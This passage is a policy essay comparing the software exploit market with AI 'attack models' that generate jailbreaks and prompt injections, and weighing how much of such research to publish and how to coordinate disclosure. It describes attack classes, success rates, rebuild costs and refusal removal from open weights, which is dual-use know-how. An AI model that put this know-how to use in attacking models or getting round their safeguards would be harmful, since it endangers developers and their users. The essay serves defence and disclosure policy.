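EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and had warned Microsoft after learning that someone had stolen it.

| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a fix for supported versions of Windows |
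| 14 April | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes EternalBlue |
| 12 May | WannaCry, a self-spreading ransomware program, uses EternalBlue to infect computers around the world |
| 27 June | NotPetya, which destroys data while posing as ransomware, uses it again |

WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted around a third of hospital trusts, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The US government later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya, and estimated that NotPetya had cost $10 billion.

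WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch, and NotPetya struck more than six weeks after WannaCry had made the flaw widely known. The NSA's warning to Microsoft still mattered a great deal, because without it the Shadow Brokers would probably have published an exploit for which no patch existed.

#### Coruna

Coruna is a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that form five complete chains. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces it through three users in less than a year.

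| When Google saw it | Who was using it | Whom they attacked |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A customer of a surveillance company | Carefully chosen targets |
| Summer 2025 | A suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users in one area who visited hacked Ukrainian websites |
| End of 2025 | A criminal group operating from China | Anyone who opened its fake finance websites on a vulnerable iPhone |

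Each user was less selective than the one before. The criminals also changed what the kit did after breaking in. Their version searched for bank details and the recovery phrases that unlock cryptocurrency accounts, and it had modules for stealing from 18 apps, nearly all of them cryptocurrency wallets. In one case they carelessly put the developers' debug version online, which is how Google learned the kit's name and the internal names of its exploits.

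Google doesn't know how Coruna spread, but says the case suggests "an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits". SecurityWeek's *Nation-State iOS Exploit Kit ‘Coruna’ Found Powering Global Attacks* reports that the security company iVerify found the kit independently. Press reports have linked Coruna's origin to a US defence contractor. Google has not confirmed this and names neither the surveillance company nor the kit's developers, though it notes that the code comments are in native English.

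Coruna was already out of date when Google first saw it. The kit worked on iPhones running software up to version 17.2.1. On 22 January 2024, about 13 months earlier, Apple had fixed the newest flaw the kit used to break in. A kit that fails against updated phones is of little use for spying on a careful official, but it can still be used to rob people who haven't installed their updates. Google also warns that several groups now have Coruna's more advanced techniques and can combine them with newly discovered flaws.

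#### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike, first sold in 2012, lets security testers imitate an attacker who has already got into a network. It is legal, and its current owner, the American company Fortra, screens customers. But the software runs on customers' own machines, and criminals obtained copies, removed the licence checks and shared the cracked software. By November 2022 Google had found 34 cracked versions.

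In 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and a health-sector security group won a US court order that let them take down servers running cracked copies of Fortra's Cobalt Strike. The three organisations linked ransomware gangs that used such copies to at least 68 attacks on healthcare organisations. In June 2024 police in several countries reported 690 internet addresses to hosting companies, which took down 593. Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80% in two years.

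That is a success, although the figure is Fortra's own. It came more than ten years after the product's launch, and by then some criminals had moved to similar tools such as Sliver and Brute Ratel.

### What governments have tried

#### Deciding whether to keep a flaw

When a US agency finds a new software flaw, it has to choose between using it and reporting it. Since about 2010 the government has had a formal procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published the current rules in November 2017, six months after the WannaCry attack.

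The agency submits the flaw to a board with members from intelligence, defence, law enforcement and civilian departments. The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do with the flaw, how likely someone else is to find it, and how useful it would be to the government. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the agency tells the maker, within seven working days where possible. If the board decides to keep it secret, it reviews the decision every year.

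The chance that someone else will find the flaw is hard to estimate. Ablon and Bogart, in RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile each year. At that rate, there is about a one in four chance that someone else will find a flaw the government keeps for five years. Other researchers' estimates are much higher.

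In the 2023 financial year the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process, including ten that it had considered in earlier years and kept. It doesn't publish how many it is still keeping, so outsiders can't judge whether the balance is reasonable. The process can also miss flaws that the government doesn't fully own. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to open a dead attacker's iPhone, then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it hadn't bought the technical details.

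Uren notes that Chinese law has required researchers to report software flaws to the state since 2021, and that Russian lawmakers were working on a similar bill in 2025. Such a rule can speed up fixes, but it can also supply a government's own hackers with flaws to exploit.

#### Export controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods need an export licence. In December 2013 its members added tools for making, delivering and controlling "intrusion software", mainly because European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. They also added the technology for developing such software.

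Security researchers objected when the US government published a draft rule on exporting intrusion technology in 2015. A researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German product would normally explain to the maker how to exploit it. Under the draft, that explanation could count as an export, and the researcher might have to wait for a licence while the flaw stayed unfixed. Companies with security teams in several countries feared that their own staff would need licences to talk to each other. Google said it might need thousands of licences.

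The US government withdrew the draft and resumed negotiations with its partners. In December 2017 the members exempted information exchanged to report flaws or respond to incidents. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

Export controls have had some effect. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a spyware company in Milan, which then had to apply for permission for each sale outside the European Union. But a company can avoid the controls by selling through another firm. According to the Atlantic Council, the spyware company QuaDream set up a separate firm, InReach, to sell its products outside Israel and avoid the European Union's export rules.

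#### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to limit the misuse of commercial hacking tools. Its participants include governments, companies such as Google, researchers and campaigners. In April 2025 more than 20 countries backed a code of practice on how states should regulate the trade and behave as customers. The participants have also been working on a code for the industry.

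The code is voluntary, and Russia, where Operation Zero is based, hasn't signed it. So far it has mainly got many of the governments that buy these tools to agree on what responsible buying involves. The Atlantic Council credits the code with mentioning brokers and resellers explicitly but finds that it contains little about what they do. The Council wants governments to make brokers reveal their suppliers, investors and parent companies before bidding for a contract, and to give certified brokers faster licences for low-risk sales. Both ideas would work only on brokers who want to sell to Western governments.

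#### Sanctions on Operation Zero

The United States sanctioned Operation Zero on 24 February 2026, the day Williams was sentenced. *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026), the listing by the US Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC), covers four people and three companies. They include Operation Zero's owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and a second exploit broker, Advance Security Solutions, which one of Zelenyuk's former associates founded.

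The Treasury alleges that Operation Zero sold the tools Williams had stolen to at least one unauthorised user, as Hansen reports for the news site MeriTalk. The Treasury also alleges that the broker's customers have used its exploits in ransomware attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*.

According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the order freezes any property the targets have under US jurisdiction, and Americans generally may not do business with them or with companies they own at least half of. The State Department also used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act for the first time. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the government used the act against people who bought and resold stolen secrets, not against the original thief.

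Because of the sanctions, an American who sells Operation Zero an exploit now risks prosecution even if they found the flaw themselves, and banks and cryptocurrency exchanges have good reason to refuse its money. But the sanctions came almost four years after Williams first contacted the broker, and they can't recover the stolen tools. Zelenyuk has also worked around US sanctions before, setting up a company in the United Arab Emirates partly to avoid earlier ones on Russian bank accounts, according to the State Department (Scoop, *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates For Theft*).

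### Where attack models differ

#### Repair

EternalBlue fails on every Windows computer that has Microsoft's fix, while retraining an AI model usually only makes an attack succeed less often.

But developers that host their own models have an advantage over software makers, because they can move many customers to a retrained version themselves. Microsoft couldn't make hospitals install its fix, and Apple couldn't update the phones that Coruna attacked.

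#### Lifespan and reliability

A good exploit works almost every time on the software it was written for, and Ablon and Bogart put the average life of a zero-day exploit at 6.9 years. A jailbreak may work on only some attempts, and the decay model for stolen attacks used half-lives of three and six months. A broker therefore could not honestly promise a customer that a jailbreak will still work several months after the sale.

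Attacks on AI models have wider reach than software exploits in one respect. A prompt injection in ordinary language may work on models from several companies, while Coruna needed 23 exploits to cover about four years of one company's phone software.

#### Making new attacks

An exploit is a single item, but an attack model keeps producing new attacks, so whoever obtains a stolen model doesn't need to go back to the supplier for more, the way Operation Zero went back to Williams.

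Attack models therefore resemble Cobalt Strike or the software around Coruna's exploits more than they resemble EternalBlue. The first two are reusable, and a criminal can add new exploits as the old ones fail, but a person still has to find those exploits. Cyber-capable models are beginning to remove that need for ordinary software. As they do, current practice in the exploit trade will become a better guide to attack models than the trade's history is.

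An attack model's skills can also leak through distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Running a software exploit many times, by contrast, doesn't teach a buyer how to find another. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to copy how it reasons. Google says it detected the campaign as it happened.

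#### Who sees the attack

A jailbreak is harder to keep secret than an iPhone exploit, because the developer of a hosted model receives every attempt and can search its records later. This makes a jailbreak less valuable to buyers who pay for secrecy.

### The market for jailbreaks and attack models

Criminals buy and sell ways of misusing AI models, but they mostly sell access. Google investigated Xanthorox, a service whose sellers advertised it as a private, custom-built AI for writing malware and scam messages. Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, and shut down the accounts involved. According to the security company Rapid7, FraudGPT, an older criminal product, is now a simple layer on top of jailbroken commercial models.

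These services need API keys, and stolen keys are actively traded. Sophos, another security company, saw sellers on criminal forums offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a case against a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other. One message to the lawyers described a website selling keys and a shared connection with more than 3,500 users.

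Analysts disagree about whether criminals have models of their own. Google found in February 2026 that criminals struggled to build models and relied on commercial ones. Flashpoint (2026) found that by the first half of the year, AI tools trained for crime and ready to run on a buyer's computer were widely available. The market may have changed in those few months. Flashpoint may also be counting open-weight models that sellers have only lightly modified, since it mentions jailbroken versions alongside specially trained ones. Both companies sell intelligence about such threats, and sellers on criminal forums exaggerate.

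These products write malware and scams. None of the reports describes a criminal selling a model built to attack other models, or a broker selling one customer exclusive use of a jailbreak. Google saw no direct attacks on frontier models by state-backed hackers during 2025. When one Chinese group wanted help planning intrusions, it simply told Gemini that it was doing security research.

The legal market is easier to see. AI developers buy jailbreaks through contests and bug bounties, and security companies sell automated attack tools to businesses that want to test their own products. Prices are low compared with those for software exploits. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5's biology safeguards, less than a hundredth of Crowdfense's price for an iPhone exploit chain.

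Low prices make sense when jailbreaks don't last and buyers have alternatives. A scammer can write emails with an open-weight model, and anyone who wants an attack model can start from the code that Yin and colleagues released. Prices could rise quickly once a prompt injection can reliably reach something valuable, such as a minister's email or a company's payment system. Exploit brokers already serve customers who want such access. According to Babel, a Ukrainian news site, the US Treasury accuses one broker, Operation Zero, of trying to develop ways to extract information from AI systems.

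### What carries over to attack models

The strongest lesson is to keep an attack model on its owner's machines. Fortra screened its customers, but screening couldn't stop people from using copies that had already leaked. An owner who hosts the model can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. But hosting alone isn't enough, because Xanthorox's operators were reselling access to models that Google and others hosted. Anyone who lets outsiders query an attack model should assume that some will try to resell their access, and should tie each account to named people and a named target.

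EternalBlue shows the value of admitting a theft early. The NSA had a reason to stay silent, since telling Microsoft meant losing an exploit it had relied on for years, but its warning gave Microsoft time to release a fix a month before the leak. A developer that suspects someone has copied its attack model or archive faces a similar choice. If it waits for proof, other developers could lose their only chance to prepare.

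Coruna shows why an archive of old attacks needs the same protection as a current one until its owner deletes it. Criminals can still use attacks on last year's models against businesses that haven't upgraded, even if the archive's owner regards them as harmless.

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process suggests how a company could decide what to do with an attack that works on someone else's model. OpenAI benefits from keeping such an attack for its own testing, while the other developer bears the risk, so the people who use the attack shouldn't make the decision alone. A company could give a vote to someone whose job is to argue for the affected developer. It could also review each attack it keeps after a few months, because attacks and models change too quickly for a yearly review. It could publish both how many attacks it kept and how many it disclosed, which the US government doesn't do.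 When it hires an outside firm to find attacks, the contract should give it the right to disclose them, so that it isn't left unable to do so, as the FBI was.

Export rules for attack models need exemptions for reporting flaws and handling incidents from the first draft to avoid repeating the Wassenaar dispute. A rule that covers "technology for making AI models fail" would apply to a researcher who emails a working jailbreak to a developer abroad, and to a company testing its own chatbot with staff in two countries. Even a well-written rule would do little about small attack models, which people can train from open-weight models in almost any country. It would have more effect on a model like GPT-Red, because very few organisations can build one.

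AI developers could reward people who report attacks, as Apple does, without waiting for governments. Apple has had to offer millions of dollars because brokers offer millions too. AI developers can still outbid the criminal market for jailbreaks cheaply, and could use this period to build a reputation for paying promptly and fixing what people report. But a state-backed group won't sell its best attack to the target, and neither will an insider with a stolen copy of an attack model.

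## What to publish, whom to tell and when

A developer who pays a bounty for an attack learns about it, but other developers whose models have the same weakness, and the customers who rely on those models, learn about it only if somebody tells them. An attack model keeps finding new attacks, so its owner has to decide each time whom to tell. The owner also has to decide how much to reveal about the model itself.

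### From a warning to the weights

An owner can disclose anything from a one-line warning to the complete model. The table lists the options roughly in order of how much they help an attacker.

| What to disclose | Who benefits | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| That a weakness exists | Customers, who can limit what an agent may do until a fix arrives | A reason to look |
| Its general class | Other developers, who can test their own models for it | An idea to develop |
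| Measured success rates | Buyers, regulators and researchers who compare products | A guide to the weakest product |
| Example attacks | Developers, who can train against them and test filters | Text to copy, which works until developers respond |
| Training method | Researchers and developers with enough computing power to use it | A plan, for someone with the money and skill to follow it |
| Code | Academics and small developers who couldn't rebuild it themselves | A working attacker after some set-up or training |
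| Attack archive | Developers who need many varied attacks for training | Thousands of attacks to try immediately |
| Weights | Researchers who want to study the attacker itself | New attacks on any target, indefinitely |

Whether an example attack or a training method is more useful depends partly on the attacker. A scammer who wants to hijack one badly defended agent this week gets more from an example attack. Someone with computing power and patience may prefer the method, because it will still be useful after developers have trained their models against the examples.

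The risk of publishing a method also depends on what it costs to train the model. OpenAI could publish GPT-Red's method with little risk that a criminal would reproduce the model, because few organisations could afford such a large training run. If an attack model fits on one machine, publishing the method and the code comes close to publishing the weights.

An owner can also share some material with only a few people. For instance, developers might receive example attacks in March, and the public might learn in June that the weakness they exploit exists.

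### Six releases compared

Researchers who built attack models in 2025 and 2026 made very different choices. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other, and rewarded the attacker for covering a grid of 120 combinations of harmful topic and attack style. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) built an attacker that works from a written safety policy instead of a fixed list of harmful requests. Jailbreak-R1 is an attack model with 7.6 billion parameters, and its Hugging Face model card, *Jailbreak-R1*, sets out who may use it.

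| Attack model | Published | Withheld or restricted | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | Training method, success rates and sample attacks | The model | To keep its attack skills from hostile users |
| J2, Scale AI's name for its persuaded attackers | Method, results and parts of conversations | The prompts that turn a model into an attacker | To prevent misuse, since converting a model is easy |
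| DACE | Training code, defender weights and a cleaned-up archive | Attacker weights; the raw archive requires an agreement not to misuse it | The attacks could help criminals |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Weights, with restricted access | Uses beyond academic research need the author's permission | Risk of misuse |
| Jailbreak-Zero | Code | No restriction mentioned in the abstract | None in the abstract |
| Shah and colleagues' attackers | Attack tooling, along with the defences | No restriction mentioned | Stronger attacks are already public, and others need the tools to check the defences |

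#### Withholding the most useful part

OpenAI's reason justifies withholding the weights, but it doesn't apply to the attacks in the paper. Wallace and colleagues printed eight randomly chosen attacks, with goals such as stealing credentials or diverting payments. The examples show older models, including GPT-5.5, following injections that GPT-5.6 resists. OpenAI therefore published the attacks once its newest model could resist them, while some customers were presumably still using GPT-5.5.

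Other companies' models had no such protection. In the announcement, Wallace and colleagues report disclosing the vending-machine flaws but don't mention warning other AI developers about the fake chain-of-thought attack. This matters less because Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell had already posted their own paper on the attack in March.

Scale AI's ethics statement says that the techniques are simple enough for any dedicated team to discover, and that the prompts stay private to prevent misuse. Both claims can be true. A dedicated team would write its own persuasive conversation, but someone with no red-teaming experience might never manage it, so withholding the prompts stops casual attackers. It's also roughly equivalent to withholding weights, since the prompts are almost all there is to a prompted attack model. But the developers whose models Scale AI converted have the best use for those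 prompts, and the statement doesn't mention giving them copies.

Yu and colleagues withheld their attacker's weights, which seem worth protecting. They ran the attacker inside several existing search programs on 320 harmful requests. With the most successful program, it broke Claude Opus 4.8 on 15.0% of the requests and GPT-5.5 on 20.9%. The untrained version of the same attacker broke them on 6.9% and 10.0%, respectively.

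However, Yu and colleagues also released the training code and described the full recipe, including the prompts that produced the attacker's first training examples. They used a single machine with eight A100 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that machine costs $384 a day, so a ten-day run would cost less than $4,000. Withholding the weights keeps the attacker from people who can't run a training job, but only delays those who can.

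Their treatment of the archive is more convincing. The public version keeps the structure of each attack and removes the operational details, so other researchers can study how varied the attacks are without getting a ready-made collection. Anyone who wants the raw version has to sign the agreement, which presumably leaves a record of who has the archive but can't stop them from copying it.

#### What the NeurIPS checklist asks

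The DACE paper includes answers to a checklist from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question is whether the paper describes safeguards for "responsible release of data or models that have a high risk for misuse". Yu and colleagues answered yes and listed the withheld weights, the cleaned-up archive and the agreement. In its guidelines, NeurIPS suggests usage rules or safety filters, acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult to provide, and asks authors to make a good-faith effort.

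A team can honestly answer yes without showing that its safeguards would stop anyone. Yu and colleagues also answered yes to the checklist's question about whether the paper discloses everything a reader needs to reproduce the main results. For a small attack model, the two answers undermine each other, because a reader who can reproduce the results can reproduce the attacker. Under its guidelines, the conference accepts "no" as an answer on releasing code, so teams aren't forced into this position. For attack models, it would be more useful to ask how much time and money a reader would need to rebuild whatever the team withheld.

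#### Asking for permission

Jailbreak-R1's permission rule is weaker than it looks. The model's listing on the hosting service Featherless, *yukiyounai/Jailbreak-R1* (2025), repeats the restriction but gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and pass on the work, including commercially. If that licence applies, anyone who has the files could legally give them to someone the author had turned away. Access controls on one site also don't restrict copies elsewhere.

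The release of Jailbreak-R1 has clearly helped some researchers. Yu and colleagues took harmful requests from its training data to start training their own attacker. They needed only the data, so releasing it without the weights would have been enough.

#### "It's already public"

Shah and colleagues think their tooling is safe to release because other papers contain stronger attacks on frontier systems, and because the attackers they trained don't seem to carry over easily to other models. Yin and colleagues' release of a stronger attacker supports the first reason. The second applies only to the finished attackers, since someone with the tooling can train a new one against a new target. That training took Shah and colleagues about 19,200 attempts per target in their prompt-injection tests.

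A better argument for publishing an attack model is that other researchers need it to check defences. Without one, they would struggle to confirm that a defence holds up against an attacker that adapts.

A paper can also give attackers new help even when it describes its attack as already public. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) studied how to remove refusals from a large open-weight model. They argue that documenting a known attack helps defenders more than attackers. But they also found that the usual method removed only about 9% as much refusal from this newer kind of model as their full method did, and they explain why. That explanation helps defenders see where the model is vulnerable, but it also helps anyone whose attempts were failing to correct them.

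Hu and colleagues give no reason in their abstract for releasing Jailbreak-Zero's code. They report that its attacks worked 99.5% of the time on GPT-4o and 96% of the time on Claude 3.5. Both models were old by the time the paper appeared in July 2026, but anyone with the code can try it on newer ones, so the age of the targets is a poor guide to the risk.

Releasing code is common in the neighbouring field of using language models to hack ordinary software. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 15 such prototypes. Thirteen of the teams discussed ethics, and ten released their code or other materials. Nine argued that defenders need to prepare, and three said their prototype wasn't sophisticated enough to be dangerous. Happe and Cito point out that one team claimed limited capability even though its results included complete success in five of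 ten simulated networks. Authors may sometimes decide to publish before they look for reasons to do so.

Happe and Cito recommend reporting specific flaws privately and releasing general tools openly. That division is hard to maintain for attack models, because a general attack model can quickly find unreported flaws in a current product.

### How coordinated disclosure works for software

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker, waits for a fix and then publishes. Researchers used to call this "responsible disclosure", but the security industry now prefers "coordinated", because the older name implied that anyone who did otherwise was irresponsible.

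The main alternative is full disclosure, which means publishing without telling the maker first. Happe and Cito trace it to the early 2000s, when makers often delayed publication or threatened to sue the researchers. Fixed deadlines are a compromise. They give the maker time to fix the flaw, but the maker can't keep it secret by doing nothing.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had these rules in early 2025:

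- The maker has 90 days to release a fix and can ask for 14 more.
- After a fix comes out, Project Zero waits 30 days before publishing, to give users time to install it.
- If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker has seven days instead of 90.

The Zero Day Initiative gave makers 120 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. Deadlines like this assume that one maker, or a few, can release a fix.

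### What changes for AI models

An attack on an AI model may work on products from many companies, so the finder often doesn't know whom to tell. Testing every product on the market would require every owner's permission. The finder can instead describe the class of attack to the major developers and let each one test its own products.

The developer may also never fully fix the problem. For example, OpenAI has made the fake chain-of-thought attack work far less often, but a patient attacker could still succeed. The finder and the developer therefore need to agree at the start on what counts as fixed. A sensible definition would set the number of test scenarios, the number of attempts and the highest acceptable success rate, and require testing with an attacker that can adapt to the new defences.

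Retraining is slow. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on their hardest direct-injection test as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. A 90-day deadline could pass before a developer finished an improvement like that. Adding a filter or restricting an agent's permissions is much faster, so it makes sense to set one deadline for temporary protection and a later one for retraining.

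Developers may also need several rounds of testing. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute attacked prototypes of OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. According to OpenAI, the teams met about once a week from May through the release of GPT-5 in August. Coordinated disclosure for software usually involves one report, one fix and much less contact.

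Attackers can study a software patch, but a developer that retrains a hosted AI model doesn't give them the old and new weights to compare. Makers of open-weight models don't have this advantage. Even with a hosted model, attackers can still run their old attacks against the new version.

### Whether publication favours defence

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that AI researchers had borrowed their views on publication from computer security. Publishing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, but they warned researchers not to assume the same of AI research. Software makers can usually remove a flaw, and the threat of publication pushes them to do so quickly, but that pressure is less useful in a field without good fixes.

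A calculation shows why the fix matters so much. Suppose a weakness would cause 100 units of harm if attackers knew of it and developers did nothing. Let *p* be the chance that attackers find it on their own, and let *r* be the share of the harm that remains after developers respond.

- If the finder says nothing, the expected harm is 100 · *p*.
- If the finder publishes everything, attackers certainly know, and the harm is 100 · *r*.

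Publishing is therefore better than silence when *r* is smaller than *p*. A good software patch can make *r* very small once users install it. Retraining an AI model leaves more of the harm in place, so publishing a model's weakness needs a stronger case that attackers would have found it anyway.

The finder can also warn developers privately. If the warning misses a share *m* of the exposed systems, the expected harm is:

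100 · *p* · (*m* + (1 − *m*) · *r*)

Here are the results with invented values of *p* = 50% and *r* = 25%:

| Choice | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Say nothing | 50 |
| Publish everything | 25 |
| Warn developers privately, missing 10% of exposed systems | about 16 |
| Warn developers privately, missing 40% of exposed systems | about 28 |

Private warnings work best when they reach nearly everyone affected. If they miss many small developers and open-weight users, publishing can be the better choice, even though it informs every attacker. But this comparison omits that published details may help attackers invent further attacks, and that a finder can publish a warning without the attack itself.

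One argument for publishing more is that attackers may well find the same weaknesses themselves. Contestants used the idea behind the fake chain-of-thought attack in thousands of submissions before OpenAI announced the attack. This is a good argument for publishing the class of an attack, but a weaker one for publishing the best attacks from an expensive model, because fewer people could find those.

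Happe and Cito quote another reply with approval, that restrictions mainly hurt people who obey the law because criminals can get equivalent tools on the black market. This is largely true of small attack models, since so much code is freely available, but nobody has shown that a criminal can buy anything like GPT-Red.

Supporters of openness also point out that other scientists can't check results without the code and data. OpenAI ran almost all of GPT-Red's published tests on its own models, so outside checks would be valuable. A few trusted assessors could repeat those tests inside OpenAI without anyone publishing the weights. But supporters also want other researchers to be able to build on the work, and that requires publication.

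Happe and Cito accept that autonomous tools can do more damage, and suggest precautions rather than secrecy, such as requiring human approval for risky steps. However, anyone who downloads the code can delete the approval step.

The case for publishing is strongest for warnings, attack classes and success rates, since defenders can use these immediately and attackers still have work to do. It is weakest for the weights of a strong attacking model. Example attacks fall in between, and waiting makes them safer to publish if developers use the time to fix the weaknesses they exploit.

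### One attack class and five developers

In a hypothetical case, a university team finds a class of prompt injection that works on agents from five developers. The team tests each agent in 100 scenarios, with up to ten attempts in each, and counts a scenario as broken if any attempt works. The team and the developers agree that an agent is adequately protected if an adaptive attacker breaks fewer than 15 scenarios.

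| Developer | How it supplies its model | Scenarios broken at first | Scenarios broken after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Large company; hosts the model and has its own attack model | 30 | 5 |
| Birch | Large company; hosts the model | 45 | 12 |
| Cedar | Ten-person company; hosts the model and has added a filter | 70 | 40 |
| Dogwood | Installs agents in hospitals and updates them twice a year | 60 | 60 |
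| Elm | Releases open weights that anyone can download | 65 | 14 on the new version, 65 on old copies |

On the first day, the team writes to all five developers. Each gets a description of the class of attack, the attacks that worked on its own agent, the test procedure and a date for the first public notice. Telling them all at once keeps any one from gaining a commercial lead, and sending each developer only its own examples limits the damage if one has a leak. The team also informs the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps when a software flaw affects several makers.

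The team shouldn't promise to wait until every developer is ready, because the slowest one would then set the date for the others' customers. If each of five developers independently had an 80% chance of meeting the target in 90 days, the chance that all five would meet it would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

By day 30 the developers should have temporary protection in place. For example, an agent could require its user's approval before sending data to a new address. This limits the harm from a successful injection, even though the model is still as vulnerable to injection as before.

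On day 90 the team announces that the weakness exists, describes its general class and tells customers which precautions to take. It holds back the example attacks and publishes the range of success rates without linking them to companies, because a ranking would direct criminals to Dogwood's hospitals. Dogwood has an update due on day 130, and the team agrees to name no one before then.

Elm can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. It doesn't know who is running them, since released weights send nothing back to their maker, as Russinovich (2026) notes in *Fool's Gold*. If half of the remaining users move to the new version every six months, 71% will still run the old one after 90 days, and about 6% will after two years. If the team waited for Elm's users to switch, it would have to stay silent for years, and those users couldn't protect themselves in the meantime. The public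 notice is the only warning many of them will get. Elm can help by asking hosting services to switch to the new version and by publishing safe settings for agents that run the old one.

If the team had found a jailbreak instead, it would have no reason to delay for Elm's sake. According to Russinovich, versions with their refusals removed appear within days of almost every popular open-weight model's release, so a jailbreak would give a criminal little that they couldn't already get from Elm's model. A prompt injection is different because the victim is the person running the model, and removing the refusals from an attacker's own copy does nothing to hijack the victim's.

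Russinovich's own defence wouldn't help Elm either. He trained open-weight models to give subtly wrong answers to dangerous questions after someone removes their refusals. In seven of the eight models he tested, 51% to 90% of such answers contained a serious error. But the method fails if an unprotected version of the same model is already public, and by design it does nothing against jailbreaks or other attacks through the prompt.

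On day 180 the team repeats its tests. If the hosted agents meet the target and Dogwood has updated, the team publishes a few example attacks and gives the rest to researchers who agree to conditions like those for DACE's raw archive. If Cedar is still at 40 scenarios, the team can hold back the examples that work on Cedar's agent. It never publishes the attack model's weights, because a new version of the attacker could break all five agents again.

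If there were evidence that criminals were using the attack, the team would set this schedule aside. It would follow something like Project Zero's seven-day rule and publish the warning and precautions, but not the examples, within a week.

### Where to report a flaw

In 2025 a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed a standard form for outsiders to report AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them, and a shared system for passing each report to everyone affected. The group's term "flaw" covers any condition that lets a system break a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone has come to harm.

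The group followed this with a working design in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They compared 12 existing reporting systems, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that many AI researchers didn't know where to report. Three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, nine allow some form of public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations.

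The forms also differ in length and scope. OpenAI's bounty form has seven fields, while one from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has 53. Google's reward programme covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere. Of the organisations, only Google and CERT ask whether the person reporting has published the flaw or is about to, although the recipients said they need this information to decide what is urgent.

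FLARE-AI lets a person write one report and send it to several developers, government agencies and public databases. The form has six required fields, and three opening questions determine which others appear: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and ends there, because even holding the evidence may be a crime. Owners of attack models that target image generators should plan for the possibility that their own archives contain such material.

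FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, because a collection of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for thieves. The person who writes a report can download it and choose who receives it, but each extra recipient adds another place it could leak from. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that small developers may find it harder to connect their systems to the service. The design suits a person reporting one flaw better than the owner of an attack model with thousands to report, so the owner would need to group the model's attacks into classes first.

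#### Bounties and sharing between developers

Bounties pay people to report flaws, but their terms can bar those people from telling anyone else. Longpre and colleagues found that Anthropic's programme on HackerOne and OpenAI's on Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, both offer some route to public disclosure. Special exercises can be stricter. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for jailbreaks of its biology safeguards put participants under a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings.

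Keeping a biology jailbreak secret is reasonable while it still works. Secrecy becomes a problem when the same jailbreak works on another company's model and the person who found it has promised not to tell anyone. Bounty terms could solve this by letting participants warn other affected developers privately, either at once or after a few weeks. The developer running the bounty could also promise to warn them.

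Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models are probably vulnerable too. Some sharing may happen privately. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. A small company like Cedar or an open-weight maker outside the group would have to learn of them from someone else, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the members exchange or how quickly.

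## What laws and company frameworks require of a model that is never released

A developer can usually decide whether to disclose a jailbreak that affects a rival's model, and it has nearly as much freedom over an attack model it keeps in-house. Many AI rules apply only when a company offers a model to others, and the American state laws that cover internal models focus on deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses.

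Suppose a Californian company with more than $500 million in annual revenue trains an attack model built like GPT-Red from the weights of its best general model. The company uses the attack model to harden products sold in Europe, and a few staff in New York can run it.

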